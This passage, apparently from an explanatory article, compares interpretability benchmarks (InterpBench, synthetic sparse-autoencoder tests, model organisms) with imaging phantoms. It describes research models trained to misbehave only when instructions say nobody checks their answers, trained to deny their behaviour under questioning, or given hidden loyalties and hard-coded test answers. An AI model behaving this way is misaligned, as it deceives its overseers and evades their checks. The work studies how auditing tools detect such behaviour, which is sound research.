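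A researcher can compare a tool's account of such a model with the program line by line, but a trained language model looks very different inside. *INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) notes that most weights and activations in a Tracr model are zero and that no two features share the same space. Real models appear to pack many more features into an activation than it has numbers, so the features overlap, which researchers call superposition. Lindner and colleagues tried to imitate this by training a compression step that squeezed the variables into fewer dimensions. The less important variables started to overlap, but the parts of the model that were entirely zero stayed that way, as Gupta and colleagues note. Tracr also leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that most language models use.

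### Networks trained to follow a known circuit

A circuit is the set of components and connections in a network that carries out a particular task. Gupta and colleagues let ordinary training produce the weights, but designed it so that the network had to use a circuit they had chosen. Their method, strict interchange intervention training, builds on interchange intervention training.

They illustrate the difference with a network that must calculate 3x + 2. Suppose it has three components, A, B and C, whose outputs add up to the answer, and the researchers want A to calculate 3x. With invented numbers, the earlier method works like this:

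1. Run the program and the network on a first input, say x = 1. The correct answer is 5.
2. Run both on a second input, say x = 4, and record the result of the step 3x in the program (12) and the output of A in the network.
3. Go back to x = 1, but overwrite the step in the program with 12. The program now gives 12 + 2 = 14.
4. Overwrite A in the network with its recorded output. Adjust the weights until the network gives 14 too.

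This leaves a loophole. Let A calculate 3x, B calculate x, and C calculate 2 − x, so the sum is always 3x + 2. When x = 1, overwriting A with its output for x = 4 gives 12 + 1 + 1 = 14, so the network passes. But B and C also depend on x, and their effects cancel out. Overwriting only B with its output for x = 4 changes the answer from 5 to 3 + 4 + 1 = 8. An interpretability tool that reported B as part of the calculation would therefore be right, but would be scored as wrong against the official answer.

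The strict version adds another step: overwrite the components that have no assigned job, and penalise the network if its answer changes. B then has to stop varying with x. One solution is A = 3x, B = 0 and C = 2, since a component outside the circuit may still contribute a constant. The network trains on a weighted sum of three penalties,

L = L(behaviour) + L(interchange) + w · L(strictness),

where the first covers ordinary wrong answers, the second covers wrong answers after an overwrite of A, and the third covers changes after an overwrite of B or C. The weight w ranged from 0.4 to 10, depending on the task. Training continued until the network passed every intervention on held-out data.

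The resulting collection, InterpBench, has 86 models. All but one follow Tracr programs, and 59 of those programs came from an existing set that GPT-4 had generated. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the full set has 121 programs. The remaining model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the right name.

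Gupta and colleagues then tested whether components outside the intended circuit affected the answer. They often did in networks from the earlier method but had little effect in the strict networks, whether the researchers replaced a component's output with its output on another input or with an average. When they used zeros instead, some outside components in the strict networks did affect the answer. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits may therefore not be entirely true, though many researchers distrust zeros as a replacement because they can push a network into states it never normally enters. The ground truth in these models thus depends partly on which intervention the researchers used to verify it.

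InterpBench used 16 of its models to compare five circuit-discovery methods, which score the connections in a network by how likely they are to belong to the circuit. It rated each method by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true connection gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, did better than subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over the network. A randomly chosen ACDC result was higher than a randomly chosen subnetwork probing result about 74% of the time. Earlier comparisons, based on circuits that people had worked out by hand, had not shown a clear difference between the two. Edge attribution patching, which estimates each connection's effect from gradients, did poorly, but a version that averages gradients over several steps was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

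The way the models were built may partly explain that ranking. Gupta and colleagues found unusually small gradients in their networks, possibly because they had trained them to perfection, and suggest that these small gradients could explain why gradient-based methods did poorly. A phantom with an unusual chemical property might similarly worsen one scanner's results.

Later work has used known circuits alongside ordinary models, and the results do not always agree. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained their own network to complete the sentences about Mary and John. The best method reached an AUROC of 0.81 on this network. Exact edge patching, which measures the effect of each connection directly instead of estimating it, reached only 0.28, below the 0.44 of random scores. Yet exact edge patching ranked first on GPT-2, an ordinary language model. Mueller and colleagues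 mention that they ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, and that measuring connections one by one may miss their combined effect.

Nobody knows the true circuit in GPT-2, so the score there measured faithfulness, which is how closely the chosen circuit reproduces the model's behaviour when researchers replace everything outside it. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, found that the worse of two circuits can score higher on faithfulness. They took ten InterpBench models, made variants of each known circuit by swapping some of its connections for others, and compared variants of equal size. They counted a circuit as better if it more often gave the full model's answer on new inputs. Under the usual kind of replacement, the worse circuit scored higher on faithfulness in 0.7% to 16.3% of pairs, depending on the model. With zeros as the replacement, the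 range was 8.4% to 70.2%. A disagreement between results on InterpBench and GPT-2 may therefore come from the different scoring methods as well as from the models.

InterpBench is of little use for testing sparse autoencoders. Gupta and colleagues chose not to test them on it because each of its models performs one small task and has too few features.

### The head phantom and the inverse crime

Researchers test sparse autoencoders on thousands of known features by generating the activations from a formula. Imaging researchers have long known the danger of this approach, which they call the inverse crime. *Implicit data crimes* (Shimron, Tamir and colleagues, 2022) describes it as testing an algorithm on simulated data that suits the algorithm so well that it improves the results.

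The Shepp–Logan head phantom shows two forms of the problem. Ten ellipses, each of uniform density, form its skull, brain and tumours. A researcher could draw them on a grid of pixels, calculate the scanner's measurements from those pixels, and then run an algorithm that assumes the same grid. The algorithm's simulated scanner, A in the earlier formula, would then match the source of the data exactly. That never happens with a patient, because a real head isn't made of pixels. According to Shimron and colleagues, earlier MRI research found that this shortcut reduces ringing, the false ripples that appear beside sharp edges.

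The researcher can avoid that mistake by calculating the measurements with exact formulas instead of a grid. A beam that passes at distance d from the centre of a circle with radius r and density μ loses 2μ√(r² − d²) to it, and ellipses have similar formulas.

The uniform densities cause a different problem, which exact formulas don't solve. Many iterative algorithms use a penalty called total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of pixels with values 0, 0, 0, 5, 5, 5 has a total variation of 5. The row 0, 1, 0, 5, 4, 5 has a total variation of 9, so the algorithm tends to flatten it into something like the first. Flattening is always right in the head phantom, because the small differences can only be noise. In a liver, they may be texture or a faint lesion. The phantom contains neither, so a test on it can't show that the algorithm erases them.

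The risk remains even with scans of real people. An MRI scanner measures spatial frequencies, with coarse shapes at the centre of the data and fine detail towards the edge. Faster scans skip some of these measurements, and an algorithm fills them in. Researchers need raw measurements to develop such algorithms, but *Deep learning for accelerated and robust MRI reconstruction* notes that these are scarce because scans are long and expensive. Many researchers therefore download finished images and calculate artificial measurements from them.

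Shimron and colleagues showed how this goes wrong. Scanners often enlarge an image by surrounding the measurements with zeros. When a researcher converts the image back into measurements, the real ones sit in the middle of a larger area, where the usual sampling patterns are densest. A test that nominally keeps 17% of the data may therefore keep 24% or 38% of the real data. In experiments with knee scans, doubling the size lowered the measured error of three types of algorithm by 26% to 42%. Image compression also lowered the measured error, in one example by 30%, although the reconstructions looked the same. The error measure didn't reveal the problem because the reference image had gone through the same processing as the test data. Algorithms trained on processed data also produced worse images when the researchers applied them to raw measurements.

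### Synthetic activations for sparse autoencoders

Synthetic tests usually build every activation as a sum of a few features, which is what sparse autoencoders assume. They are the closest counterpart in interpretability to testing total variation reconstruction on the Shepp-Logan phantom, whose ten ellipses of uniform intensity fit that method's assumption that images consist of flat regions with sharp edges.

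Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, ran a simple test of this type. They created 3,200 features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them at varying strengths. They gave the autoencoders the correct settings of 3,200 features with 20 active at a time. When all the features were equally common, a design called TopK recovered 99.9% of them. Korznikov and colleagues then made some features far more common than others, as seems to be the case in real models. The most common appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. TopK's recovery fell to 43%, which showed that its earlier score had depended on the features being equally common.

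The other three designs recovered almost nothing even on the convenient data. On the more realistic data they recovered 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them among the most common. Yet they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations, which many researchers would have taken as a good sign. An auditor looking for a behaviour that a model rarely shows might be most interested in the features these autoencoders missed.

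Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a larger and more structured test. It places 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Most of the features belong to trees in which a specific feature can be active only if a more general one is, as "golden retriever" requires "dog", and in which two alternatives such as "dog" and "bird" can't be active together. To produce an activation, the program does the following:

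1. It draws a set of active features at random, with some pairs more likely to occur together than others.
2. It removes any combination that the trees forbid.
3. It gives each remaining feature i a random strength cᵢ.
4. It adds up the directions dᵢ and a constant b, which gives the activation a = Σ cᵢdᵢ + b.

The researchers measured how well each autoencoder feature tracked its best-matching true feature. They used F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real cases detected, and has a maximum of 1. The best autoencoder reached about 0.88. Simple probes trained with the correct answers averaged 0.974, so the activations contained information that the autoencoders failed to extract.

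Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call this a best-case scenario and argue, much as Zhong and colleagues do for Pando, that a design that fails here is unlikely to work on a real language model. Such a failure can't be blamed on real models violating the tool's assumptions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also say that nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly they are correlated, and that real networks may contain phenomena nobody has thought to include. Still, their benchmark reproduces several patterns that researchers had already seen in autoencoders trained on language models.

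Even the ranking of designs depends on how the builder made the data. Matryoshka autoencoders, which have to learn general features before specific ones, did best on SynthSAEBench but were one of three designs that failed the simpler test. The trees in SynthSAEBench seem to suit this design, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Matryoshka autoencoders stayed ahead when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the depth of the trees. The two tests also differ in how crowded the features are, how many features the autoencoders have, and how the researchers scored the results.

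Synthetic activations can also test the measures used to evaluate interpretability tools. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) compared quality measures that researchers use on real language models with the true quality of autoencoders trained on SynthSAEBench. In some settings, a measure meant to show how well an autoencoder isolates a misleading association gave lower scores to the better autoencoders. The test could not cover two other measures because they need real language. One of these evaluates the automatic labels that investigator agents read instead of the raw features.

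### Language models with implanted behaviours

A compiled program can't flatter a user or favour one country's interests, so researchers test tools on that kind of behaviour using model organisms, which they most often train on demonstrations or documents.

Demonstrations are conversations in which an assistant behaves in the desired way. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure in detail for five organisms made from Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba. Each organism misbehaves only when its instructions suggest that nobody is checking its answers.

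In one training example, a graduate wants to break a lease and assumes, based on two friends' experience, that a month's rent will cover the penalty. One version of the instructions says that human reviewers audit every answer, and the other says that answers reach the user unfiltered. The prompts are otherwise identical. The model learns to explain the flaw in the graduate's reasoning when it sees the first version and to agree with that reasoning when it sees the second. Further examples with ordinary instructions, or none, teach it to behave well by default. Each model organism trained on about 7,200 examples, all written by Claude Sonnet 4.5.

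The same Claude model also judged whether the finished organisms showed the behaviour. If its concept of agreeing with a flawed argument is narrow, the training examples and the judgements will both be narrow in the same way, and the scores won't reveal it. This resembles the MRI tests in which the reference image had gone through the same processing as the data.

Researchers can give a test model a behaviour by training it on documents that describe that behaviour. A language model writes many articles, reports and forum posts that treat the behaviour as an established fact about the test model, for instance that it cheats on impossible programming tasks by writing out the expected answers. The test model learns to predict this text without seeing any conversations in which it cheats. If the training succeeds, it begins to act as the documents describe.

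The two methods may leave different things for a tool to find, so the choice between them can change how well the tool scores. Demonstrations can teach the organism their style and subject matter as well as the behaviour. Documents teach it a description of the behaviour in words, so a tool that reads out those words may have found a memorised statement rather than the tendency to act on it.

A new organism may also reveal its behaviour when asked directly. A tool might then get credit for finding what a plain question would have revealed, which is the elicitation confounder that Pando was designed to avoid. A model with a dangerous hidden goal might not reveal it so readily. Researchers therefore often add a second round of training, in which they question the organism in many ways and train it to favour denials over confessions.

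A second round of training, which teaches the model to deny its behaviour, isn't always necessary. Kane and colleagues tried ten ways of extracting an admission from their five organisms, such as starting the model's answer with the opening words of a confession. The organisms' answers revealed the behaviour no more often than those of comparison models without it. The extra training also carries risks. A tool could respond to the trained denial rather than to the behaviour, which would help it on the test but not on an unmodified model. The training might also weaken the behaviour it is supposed to hide.

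### Certifying the contents

A phantom's recipe does not guarantee its contents. The manufacturer may mix a solution wrongly, water may evaporate, and T1 changes with temperature. Standards bodies therefore measure phantoms independently. For example, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology measures the solutions in the MRI system phantom with laboratory instruments.

Model organisms need this even more, because training does not reliably produce the intended behaviour. Kane and colleagues needed organisms for a test of their own auditing method, and took thirteen from AuditBench, a public suite that Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues released in 2026. Other researchers had built these organisms from Qwen3-14B. Before using them, Kane and colleagues checked whether each one did what its documentation said. They preregistered two criteria, meaning that they fixed them in advance:

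- On prompts designed to trigger the behaviour, the organism must show it more than 50% of the time.
- It must show it clearly more often than the original Qwen3-14B. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference must be above 20 percentage points.

The second criterion matters for behaviours that ordinary models already have. If an organism flattered users in 60% of its answers and the original model did so in 45%, the organism would meet the first criterion, but most of its flattery would have come from the original model.

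Only seven of the thirteen organisms met both.

| Met both criteria | Did not |
|---|---|
| Scepticism about AI regulation | Hidden messages about AI welfare in synthetic data |
| Refusing help that could harm animals | Deferring to users' mistakes |
| Uncritical praise for Anthropic researchers | Flattery |
| Invented citations | Reward functions that an AI could exploit |
| Encouraging emotional attachment | Secret loyalty to Russian interests |
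| Defending the dignity of objects | Self-promotion |
| Hard-coded answers to test cases | |

Using such organisms without checking them can badly distort a validation. Suppose a tool detects 90% of the behaviours that are present and never raises a false alarm. If only seven of thirteen organisms behave as documented, the tool would detect about six behaviours, and a researcher who trusted the documentation would put its detection rate at 48%.

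The six organisms that failed may still have the documented behaviours, because the thresholds are demanding and some of the behaviours are subtle by design. For the secret loyalty, the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was instructed to focus on whether an answer's conclusion favoured the Russian state. An organism that slanted its choice of facts but reached a neutral conclusion would have scored zero. The result also applies only to these organisms and prompts, and another team using other prompts might pass a different set.

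The criteria also don't require an organism to behave normally when nothing triggers it. One that praised everybody's work, not just Anthropic researchers', could still pass. A fuller certificate would include how often the behavior appears on matched prompts without the trigger. Kane and colleagues wrote such prompts, including one that is identical except that the user works at OpenAI.

Strict certification selects model organisms whose behaviour is frequent and easy for a judge to recognise, so a tool that does well on them may still miss rare or faint behaviour. Such certification also covers only what the organism does. Researchers can verify which components of an InterpBench model carry out the calculation, but nobody has an independent record of what training changed inside a model organism.

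## Checking whether a test model is realistic enough

Certifying what a test model does doesn't establish that it is as hard to interpret as the model being audited. A test object may differ from the real thing in many ways that don't affect the tool and in one that does, as doped water did for T1 mapping. So realism is best defined for a particular tool. A test object is realistic enough if the tool would do about as well on the real thing. Radiologists have tested how much a target's surroundings matter by putting the same lesion into two different necks.

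### The same lesion in two necks

*Comparison of low-contrast detectability between uniform and anatomically realistic phantoms* (Conzelmann, Genske and colleagues, 2021) used two types of neck phantom with identical outlines. One was solid acrylic. The other was 3D-printed from a patient's CT scan and reproduced the anatomy, including the jaw and blood vessels. Each phantom held at most one lesion, a rod 10 mm across, always in the same place beside the throat. The lesions were darker than their surroundings by a known amount, between 4 and 38 Hounsfield units (HU).

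Seven radiologists each looked at 640 sets of four images. One image in each set contained a lesion and the radiologist had to pick it, so guessing would give 25% correct. Because nobody could decline to answer, a radiologist's caution or boldness made no difference.

| Lesion contrast | Correct, uniform neck | Correct, anatomical neck |
|---|---|---|
| 9 HU (uniform) or 10 HU (anatomical) | 89.5% | 52.9% |
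| 18 HU | 99.6% | 55.5% |
| 30 HU | 100% | 91.1% |
| 38 HU | 100% | 97.5% |

Lesions in the anatomical neck phantom needed a contrast of 30 HU to be about as visible as 9 HU lesions in the plain acrylic one. A hospital that relied on the acrylic phantom would think its radiologists could see lesions with about a third of the contrast they actually need.

The background also affected the comparison between reconstruction algorithms. Conzelmann and colleagues scanned both necks at a radiation dose of 5.6 milligray and again at a quarter of that. They reconstructed every scan with filtered back projection and with AIDR 3D, an iterative algorithm.

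| Algorithm | Uniform, full dose | Uniform, low dose | Anatomical, full dose | Anatomical, low dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered back projection | 83.6% | 55.4% | 74.6% | 68.2% |
| AIDR 3D | 85.0% | 80.7% | 81.1% | 73.0% |

In the uniform neck phantom, the iterative algorithm seemed to allow a 75% dose cut with almost no loss of detection, and at low dose it outperformed filtered back projection by 25 points. In the anatomical neck phantom, its advantage was 5 points, which was not statistically significant, and the dose cut reduced detection with both algorithms.

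These averages cover different lesions. The uniform-neck averages include only the 4 and 9 HU lesions, because readers found the others almost every time, while the anatomical averages include all four contrasts. But the difference remains for lesions of similar overall difficulty. At low dose, AIDR 3D's lead was about 26 points for the 9 HU lesion in the uniform acrylic neck and 5 points for the 30 HU lesion in the anatomical neck. AIDR 3D may have a real but small advantage in the anatomical neck, which an experiment with seven readers could easily miss.

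In acrylic, the main obstacle is random speckle, which iterative reconstruction is good at removing. Anatomy adds a coarse pattern, and radiologists have to distinguish the lesion from that pattern at any dose. The standard noise measurement did not capture this difficulty. Low-dose AIDR 3D images had less noise than full-dose filtered back projection images in the anatomical neck, but not in acrylic. The algorithm therefore seemed more effective at removing noise in the anatomical neck, even though it helped radiologists find lesions less there.

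The experiment also has limits. The radiologists knew where a lesion would be, which they rarely know in a clinic, and they were tested on a printed neck rather than a patient. An earlier CT study found that liver texture made almost no difference to detection, but Conzelmann and colleagues point out that the texture in that study looked much like the plain water it was meant to differ from.

### How much realism is enough

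Whether a test model is realistic enough depends on the program being tested. In radiotherapy, physicists use image registration software to work out how tissue has moved or changed shape between two scans. *Quality Assurance of Deformable Image Registration Algorithms* (2015) tested two commercial programs, Velocity and MIM, on patients' prostate and head-and-neck images that had been warped by a known amount. It also tested them on simplified versions in which the whole image contained only one to five uniform tissue levels, with realistic noise added. In each test, it measured how far the program's estimate was from the true warp.

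Both programs became more accurate when the images had two levels instead of one, and improved little after that. With three levels, Velocity was about as accurate as on the original patient images. MIM was still more accurate on the originals than on the five-level versions, presumably because it uses detail that the simplified images lack, so a test on a five-level phantom would underestimate its accuracy. Iterative reconstruction, however, looked better in the acrylic neck than in the anatomical one, so a phantom that is too simple can make a tool look either better or worse than it is.

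Even a phantom with the right structure represents only one body. In *Effect of obesity on ability to lower exposure*, Herts, Schreiner and colleagues (2020) placed faint artificial lesions in the liver of an abdomen phantom 30 cm wide. They scanned it alone and then inside a 5 cm ring of material that absorbs X-rays as fat does. They gave the larger phantom three times the exposure. Matching the noise in the thin phantom would have taken more than seven times the exposure, which hospitals would not accept.

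Six readers rated how confident they were that a lesion was present. Herts and colleagues summarised the ratings as an AUC, the same measure as InterpBench's AUROC, here for telling areas with a lesion from areas without. They accepted a cut in exposure if they could show that it lowered the AUC by less than 10%. A cut of one third passed in both phantoms. This was the effect of a cut of two thirds:

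| Phantom and algorithm | AUC, full exposure | AUC, exposure cut by 67% | Passed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin, filtered back projection | 0.990 | 0.917 | Yes |
| Thin, iterative | 0.986 | 0.940 | Yes |
| Obese, filtered back projection | 0.916 | 0.779 | No |
| Obese, iterative | 0.914 | 0.827 | No |

A hospital that had tested the larger cut only on the thin phantom would have approved it, and its radiologists would probably have missed more lesions in obese patients. Herts and colleagues acknowledge that the ring represents only one kind of obesity, because it imitates fat under the skin and not fat around the organs.

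### Printed lungs and super phantoms

Deep-learning reconstruction makes simple phantoms even less informative, because the sharpness and noise of the reconstructed images depend on the object being scanned. Im, Halliburton and colleagues therefore printed a replica of part of a patient's left lung, including hazy patches of tumour called ground-glass opacities (*Patient-derived PixelPrint phantoms for evaluating clinical imaging performance*, 2024). The printer varied the density of the plastic from point to point to match the patient's CT scan. In an earlier study of such phantoms, readers rated the quality of phantom and patient lung images about the same.

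The team, which included Philips employees, tested how far a Philips deep-learning algorithm could lower the dose without making the images worse than standard ones from filtered back projection. They scanned the lung at doses from 0.5 to 20 milligray, inside a small and a medium ring that imitated bodies of different sizes. For the small body, measurements of noise and contrast suggested a possible dose cut of 67% to 96%, depending on the algorithm's noise-reduction setting. When the researchers also compared the structures in each image with a high-dose scan of the same phantom, the estimate fell to between 25% and 83%. They suggest that the algorithm can reduce noise to almost any level but cannot always recover fine detail. A phantom made of smooth cylinders could not have revealed this problem because it has no fine detail to lose.

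This realism has drawbacks. The reference for those comparisons was itself a scan, reconstructed with filtered back projection, so the ground truth was the best available image of the lung rather than an independent record of its structure. The researchers also had only one patient's anatomy and lacked the raw data from that patient's own scan, so they could not check whether the algorithm affected images of the phantom and the patient in the same way.

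In *Super phantoms*, Manohar, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2024) propose phantoms that reproduce how organs function as well as how they look. They argue that standard phantoms allow only a first round of technical improvement, so developers discover many faults only after they start scanning people. They define a super phantom as one that reproduces, under controlled laboratory conditions, the features of anatomy and function that matter most for a particular imaging task. One example is a breast model with channels that carry cow's blood at a chosen oxygen level. Another is a pig's heart kept beating outside the body in an MRI scanner.

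Manohar and colleagues propose super phantoms but don't measure how much better they predict results in patients. They also want super phantoms to have independent reference measurements, as the MRI system phantom already does. Model organisms resemble the pig's heart more than the acrylic neck, because researchers start with a complicated object they didn't build from known parts and control only some of what it does.

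### The traces of narrow fine-tuning

Most model organisms come from narrow fine-tuning, which means further training an existing model on examples that all concern one subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that this training can leave a signal that is easy to find even when the model is processing unrelated text.

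Their method compares the fine-tuned model with the original:

1. Run both models on 10,000 ordinary web passages.
2. At a middle layer, subtract the original model's activations from those of the fine-tuned model, for each of the first five tokens.
3. Average the differences over all the passages, separately for each of the five positions.
4. Translate each average into words, with the logit lens or a related method called Patchscope.
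5. Steer the fine-tuned model with the average, and see what it writes.

For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the words included "Culinary" and "masterful". When the researchers steered this model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began a cake-baking manual instead. Another model had acquired a preference for cats after training only on lists of numbers, and its average difference still translated into "cat" and "kitty".

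Minder and colleagues tried this on 33 model organisms built from seven models. They gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also ask each pair of models five questions. It identified at least the general subject of the training for 91% of the organisms. An agent that could ask 50 questions but had no access to activations did so for 39%. The first agent also did better at the details, earning one of the top two grades for 30% of the organisms, compared with 1% for the second agent.

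The researchers suspect overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model can improve its predictions by representing cakes all the time, whatever the text. They tested this by removing the average difference, which they write as δ̄, from the fine-tuned model's activations. With h₀ for the original model's activation and h₁ for the fine-tuned model's, the replacement is

h = P h₀ + (I − P) h₁, where P = δ̄δ̄ᵀ / ‖δ̄‖².

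This replacement takes the part of the activation along δ̄ from the original model and the rest from the fine-tuned one. In an invented example with two numbers, let δ̄ = (1, 0), the original activation h₀ = (2, 4) and the fine-tuned activation h₁ = (5, 3). The result is (2, 3). The replacement made all three tested models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data. Two of them became better at predicting ordinary web text, as expected if the constant signal was a form of overfitting. The result for the third was unclear because almost any such replacement disrupted that model.

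Subtracting the original model helps the tool a great deal, much as a scan of the same neck from before the lesion appeared would help a radiologist by removing most of the confusing anatomy. But Szablewski and colleagues note that many advanced models have no natural counterpart to compare with. A developer that keeps earlier versions of its model can use one as the reference, though the difference will also include everything else the model learned in between.

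That extra learning may matter less than expected for a narrow implant. Minder and colleagues repeated the test using the model from before its chat training as the reference, so the difference also included everything it had learned about conversation. The agent did about as well as before. When they examined ordinary chat training alone, which covers many subjects, they found little or no readable trace. Good results on a narrow organism are therefore weak evidence that a tool could find a behaviour a model acquired during broad training.

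### One behaviour, seven training methods

Researchers have to hold a behaviour constant to find out whether a training method makes it unusually easy to detect. A model that mentions submarines in nearly every answer about war will be easier to detect than one that does so occasionally, regardless of how each was trained. In a July 2026 study, Szablewski and colleagues built 61 model organisms with this problem in mind.

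Each organism had one of three harmless habits: giving false advice about cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing submarines into military discussions. The organisms came from two small models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. The researchers taught the habits using demonstrations, documents and preference training, in which the model learns to favour one of two answers to the same prompt. They applied each method with and without unrelated data, making six versions.

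The seventh method, which the researchers call integrated training, was meant to be more realistic. OLMo's developers have published all its training data, so the researchers could repeat its original preference training with less than 2.5% of the examples changed or added. The model then picked up the habit along with everything else it learned at that stage.

They matched the versions of each habit as follows:

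1. Collect prompts that should trigger the habit, such as questions about food, and have a judge model count the share of answers that show it.
2. Take the share for the integrated version as the target.
3. Train the other versions with different learning rates and amounts of data until their shares come close to it.
4. Check the match on new prompts. All versions came within six percentage points, except the OLMo cake models trained on documents, which were slightly lower.
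5. Check prompts that should not trigger the habit. It appeared in 0.14% of answers on average.

The versions needed very different amounts of training to reach similar rates. For the OLMo cake habit, which appeared in roughly 30% of relevant answers, one model trained on 960 documents, while the integrated version trained on 378,301 preference pairs, about 2.4% of which concerned the false facts. The researchers also showed ordinary answers from each model to an investigator that had no interpretability tool. The OLMo submarine models trained on documents were too easy to detect this way, so the main results leave them out.

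The team then trained 96 students. Each student started as a clean copy of one of the two small models and learned from answers written by a teacher built on the other. The teacher was either an organism or a model whose prompt described the habit. The team also matched the students' rates.

To test activation oracles, they collected activation differences on prompts unrelated to the habit and asked the oracle for general descriptions. The investigator model read these descriptions and made guesses, and the table gives the average share that were correct.

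| Models under test | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| All trained organisms | 41.1% |
| Integrated training only | 10.8% |
| Students of all trained organisms | 16.3% |
| Students of organisms trained on demonstrations | 28.9% |
| Students of organisms trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Students of organisms with preference training | 5.6% |

Testing the oracle only on the usual kinds of organism would make it look much better than testing it on students, even though both kinds of model show the habit about equally often. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual training texts have an unnatural style, which leaves a signature in the model. A student lacks that signature because it learns from answers in its teacher's ordinary style.

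No ranking of the training methods held for every habit and model. A method that made the cake habit easy to read might make the Italian food habit hard to read, and the order could change again between OLMo and Gemma. The main exception was integrated training, which ranked at or near the bottom for activation oracles and steering in every family. The source of the examples also mattered. When the researchers retrained the submarine models on newly generated conversations instead of adapted existing ones, the habit became harder to read even though the models showed it at the same rate. Chance variation in training explains little of this, at least for the cake models, since shuffling their training data barely changed the scores.

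The low score for integrated training does not prove that the method is realistic. The method resembles normal development more closely than the others, but it alters only one stage of training, in very small models with trivial habits. Part of the gap may come from the comparison with a reference model, because the integrated OLMo versions branched off before preference training. The difference from their starting point may therefore include everything they learned in that stage.

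### Does mixing in unrelated data remove the traces?

If overfitting to one subject causes the traces, adding examples about other subjects should weaken them. Minder and colleagues trained model organisms on 40,000 documents about a false fact, plus up to 80,000 ordinary web passages. Adding one passage for every ten documents substantially reduced the traces. With equal amounts, no agent averaged above 2 out of 5, a grade for identifying little more than the general subject. They recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible while ensuring the model still learns the intended facts.

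The last condition matters because mixing also weakened the implant. Mixing reduced the traces most in Llama 3.2 1B, where they fell to the level of an untrained comparison at a ratio of ten to one, but that model also learned the false facts less well. Some of the apparent benefit may therefore come from weakening the behaviour rather than hiding it better.

When Szablewski and colleagues controlled for this by matching the rates, the benefit became unreliable. They compared OLMo versions with and without an equal quantity of unrelated data mixed in. For activation oracles, mixing made the habit clearly harder to read in two of eight comparisons, clearly easier in two and about the same in four. Logit lens results leaned towards the expected effect, but many were too close to noise to use.

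The two studies differ in other ways that could matter. Minder and colleagues used 40,000 documents and report that training on fewer weakens the traces. Szablewski and colleagues' document-trained models needed hundreds of documents, or about a thousand, so there may have been less overfitting to undo. The unrelated data for the preference and demonstration models also came from a collection in which about 36% of the examples were duplicates.

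Mixing general conversations into the training data can also cause damage. Wang and colleagues, who retrained some of the Pando models, also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to show demographic biases when answering medical questions. Mixing made the model's written reasoning less like the original's in all six comparisons. The model had picked up the style of the added text. With one collection, 11.1% of its solutions used bullet lists, compared with 1.5% for the original model. Mixing also had no benefit, since their organisms had almost no readable trace even without it. They therefore advise against adding chat data unless there is another reason for it.

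These results support checking for traces first and mixing only if traces appear. A builder who mixes should measure the behaviour again afterwards. If mixing has weakened it, a tool may fail on the new organism because there is less to find.

### Measuring distance from the original model

Most builders of model organisms have reported little beyond how often the behaviour appears. Wang and colleagues propose measuring five properties. They convert four of these measurements to a scale on which 1 means the organism is indistinguishable from the original model.

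| Property | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | How often it appears with the trigger, and on matched prompts without it |
| Knowledge | Accuracy on multiple-choice questions from many fields, and on questions from the organism's own field where it has one |
| Conversation | A judge model's rating of its answers |
| Natural reasoning | How often a judge model can tell its worked solutions to maths problems from the original's |
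| Natural activations | Share of words decoded from the activation difference that relate to the implant |

Checking only whether a test model shows the intended habit can miss serious damage. Wang and colleagues examined two cake organisms from the suite by Szablewski and colleagues that showed the habit equally often. One answered ordinary questions normally, but the other repeated itself. In 80 of the released Pando models, conversation scores were 86% of the original model's, and natural reasoning scores were only 47%.

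Their remedy has two parts. They prefer preference training to imitation of fixed answers, because it preserved more of the medical models' competence. Then they merge the trained model with the original by averaging the weights:

W = (1 − q) W₀ + q W₁.

W₀ is a weight in the original model, W₁ is the same weight after training, and q is the fraction of the change to keep. For example, if a weight were 0.50 before training and 0.60 after, then with q = 0.8 the merged weight would be 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.58. The merged model is the same as the trained model at q = 1 and the original model at q = 0.

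The method works only if merging removes the damage before it removes the behaviour. In one organism that recommended more aggressive treatment for young patients, merging down to q = 0.8 left the rate of biased answers at or slightly above its starting level of 72%. At q = 0.6 and below, the bias was too weak to meet the researchers' threshold. Over the range tested, merging towards the original model also raised the organism's score for medical knowledge from 0.82 to 0.97 and for natural reasoning from 0.91 to 1.

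### Why realism can help a tool or hinder it

Undamaged models were easier to read with the logit lens. Wang and colleagues saw this tendency first in their retrained Pando models and again in 19 organisms from the suite by Szablewski and colleagues. The lens's success had a rank correlation of 0.76 with general knowledge, 0.61 with conversation and 0.58 with natural reasoning, where 1 would mean an identical order. This seems to conflict with the result that integrated training, the most realistic method in that suite, often makes a habit harder to read.

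Both can be true because a test model can be unrealistic in two separate ways. It may be damaged, which could garble the signal that the lens reads, or its training may have left an unusually strong trace, which makes the behaviour too easy to find. With invented success rates for a tool, the combination could look like this:

| | Strong trace from narrow training | Weak trace from realistic training |
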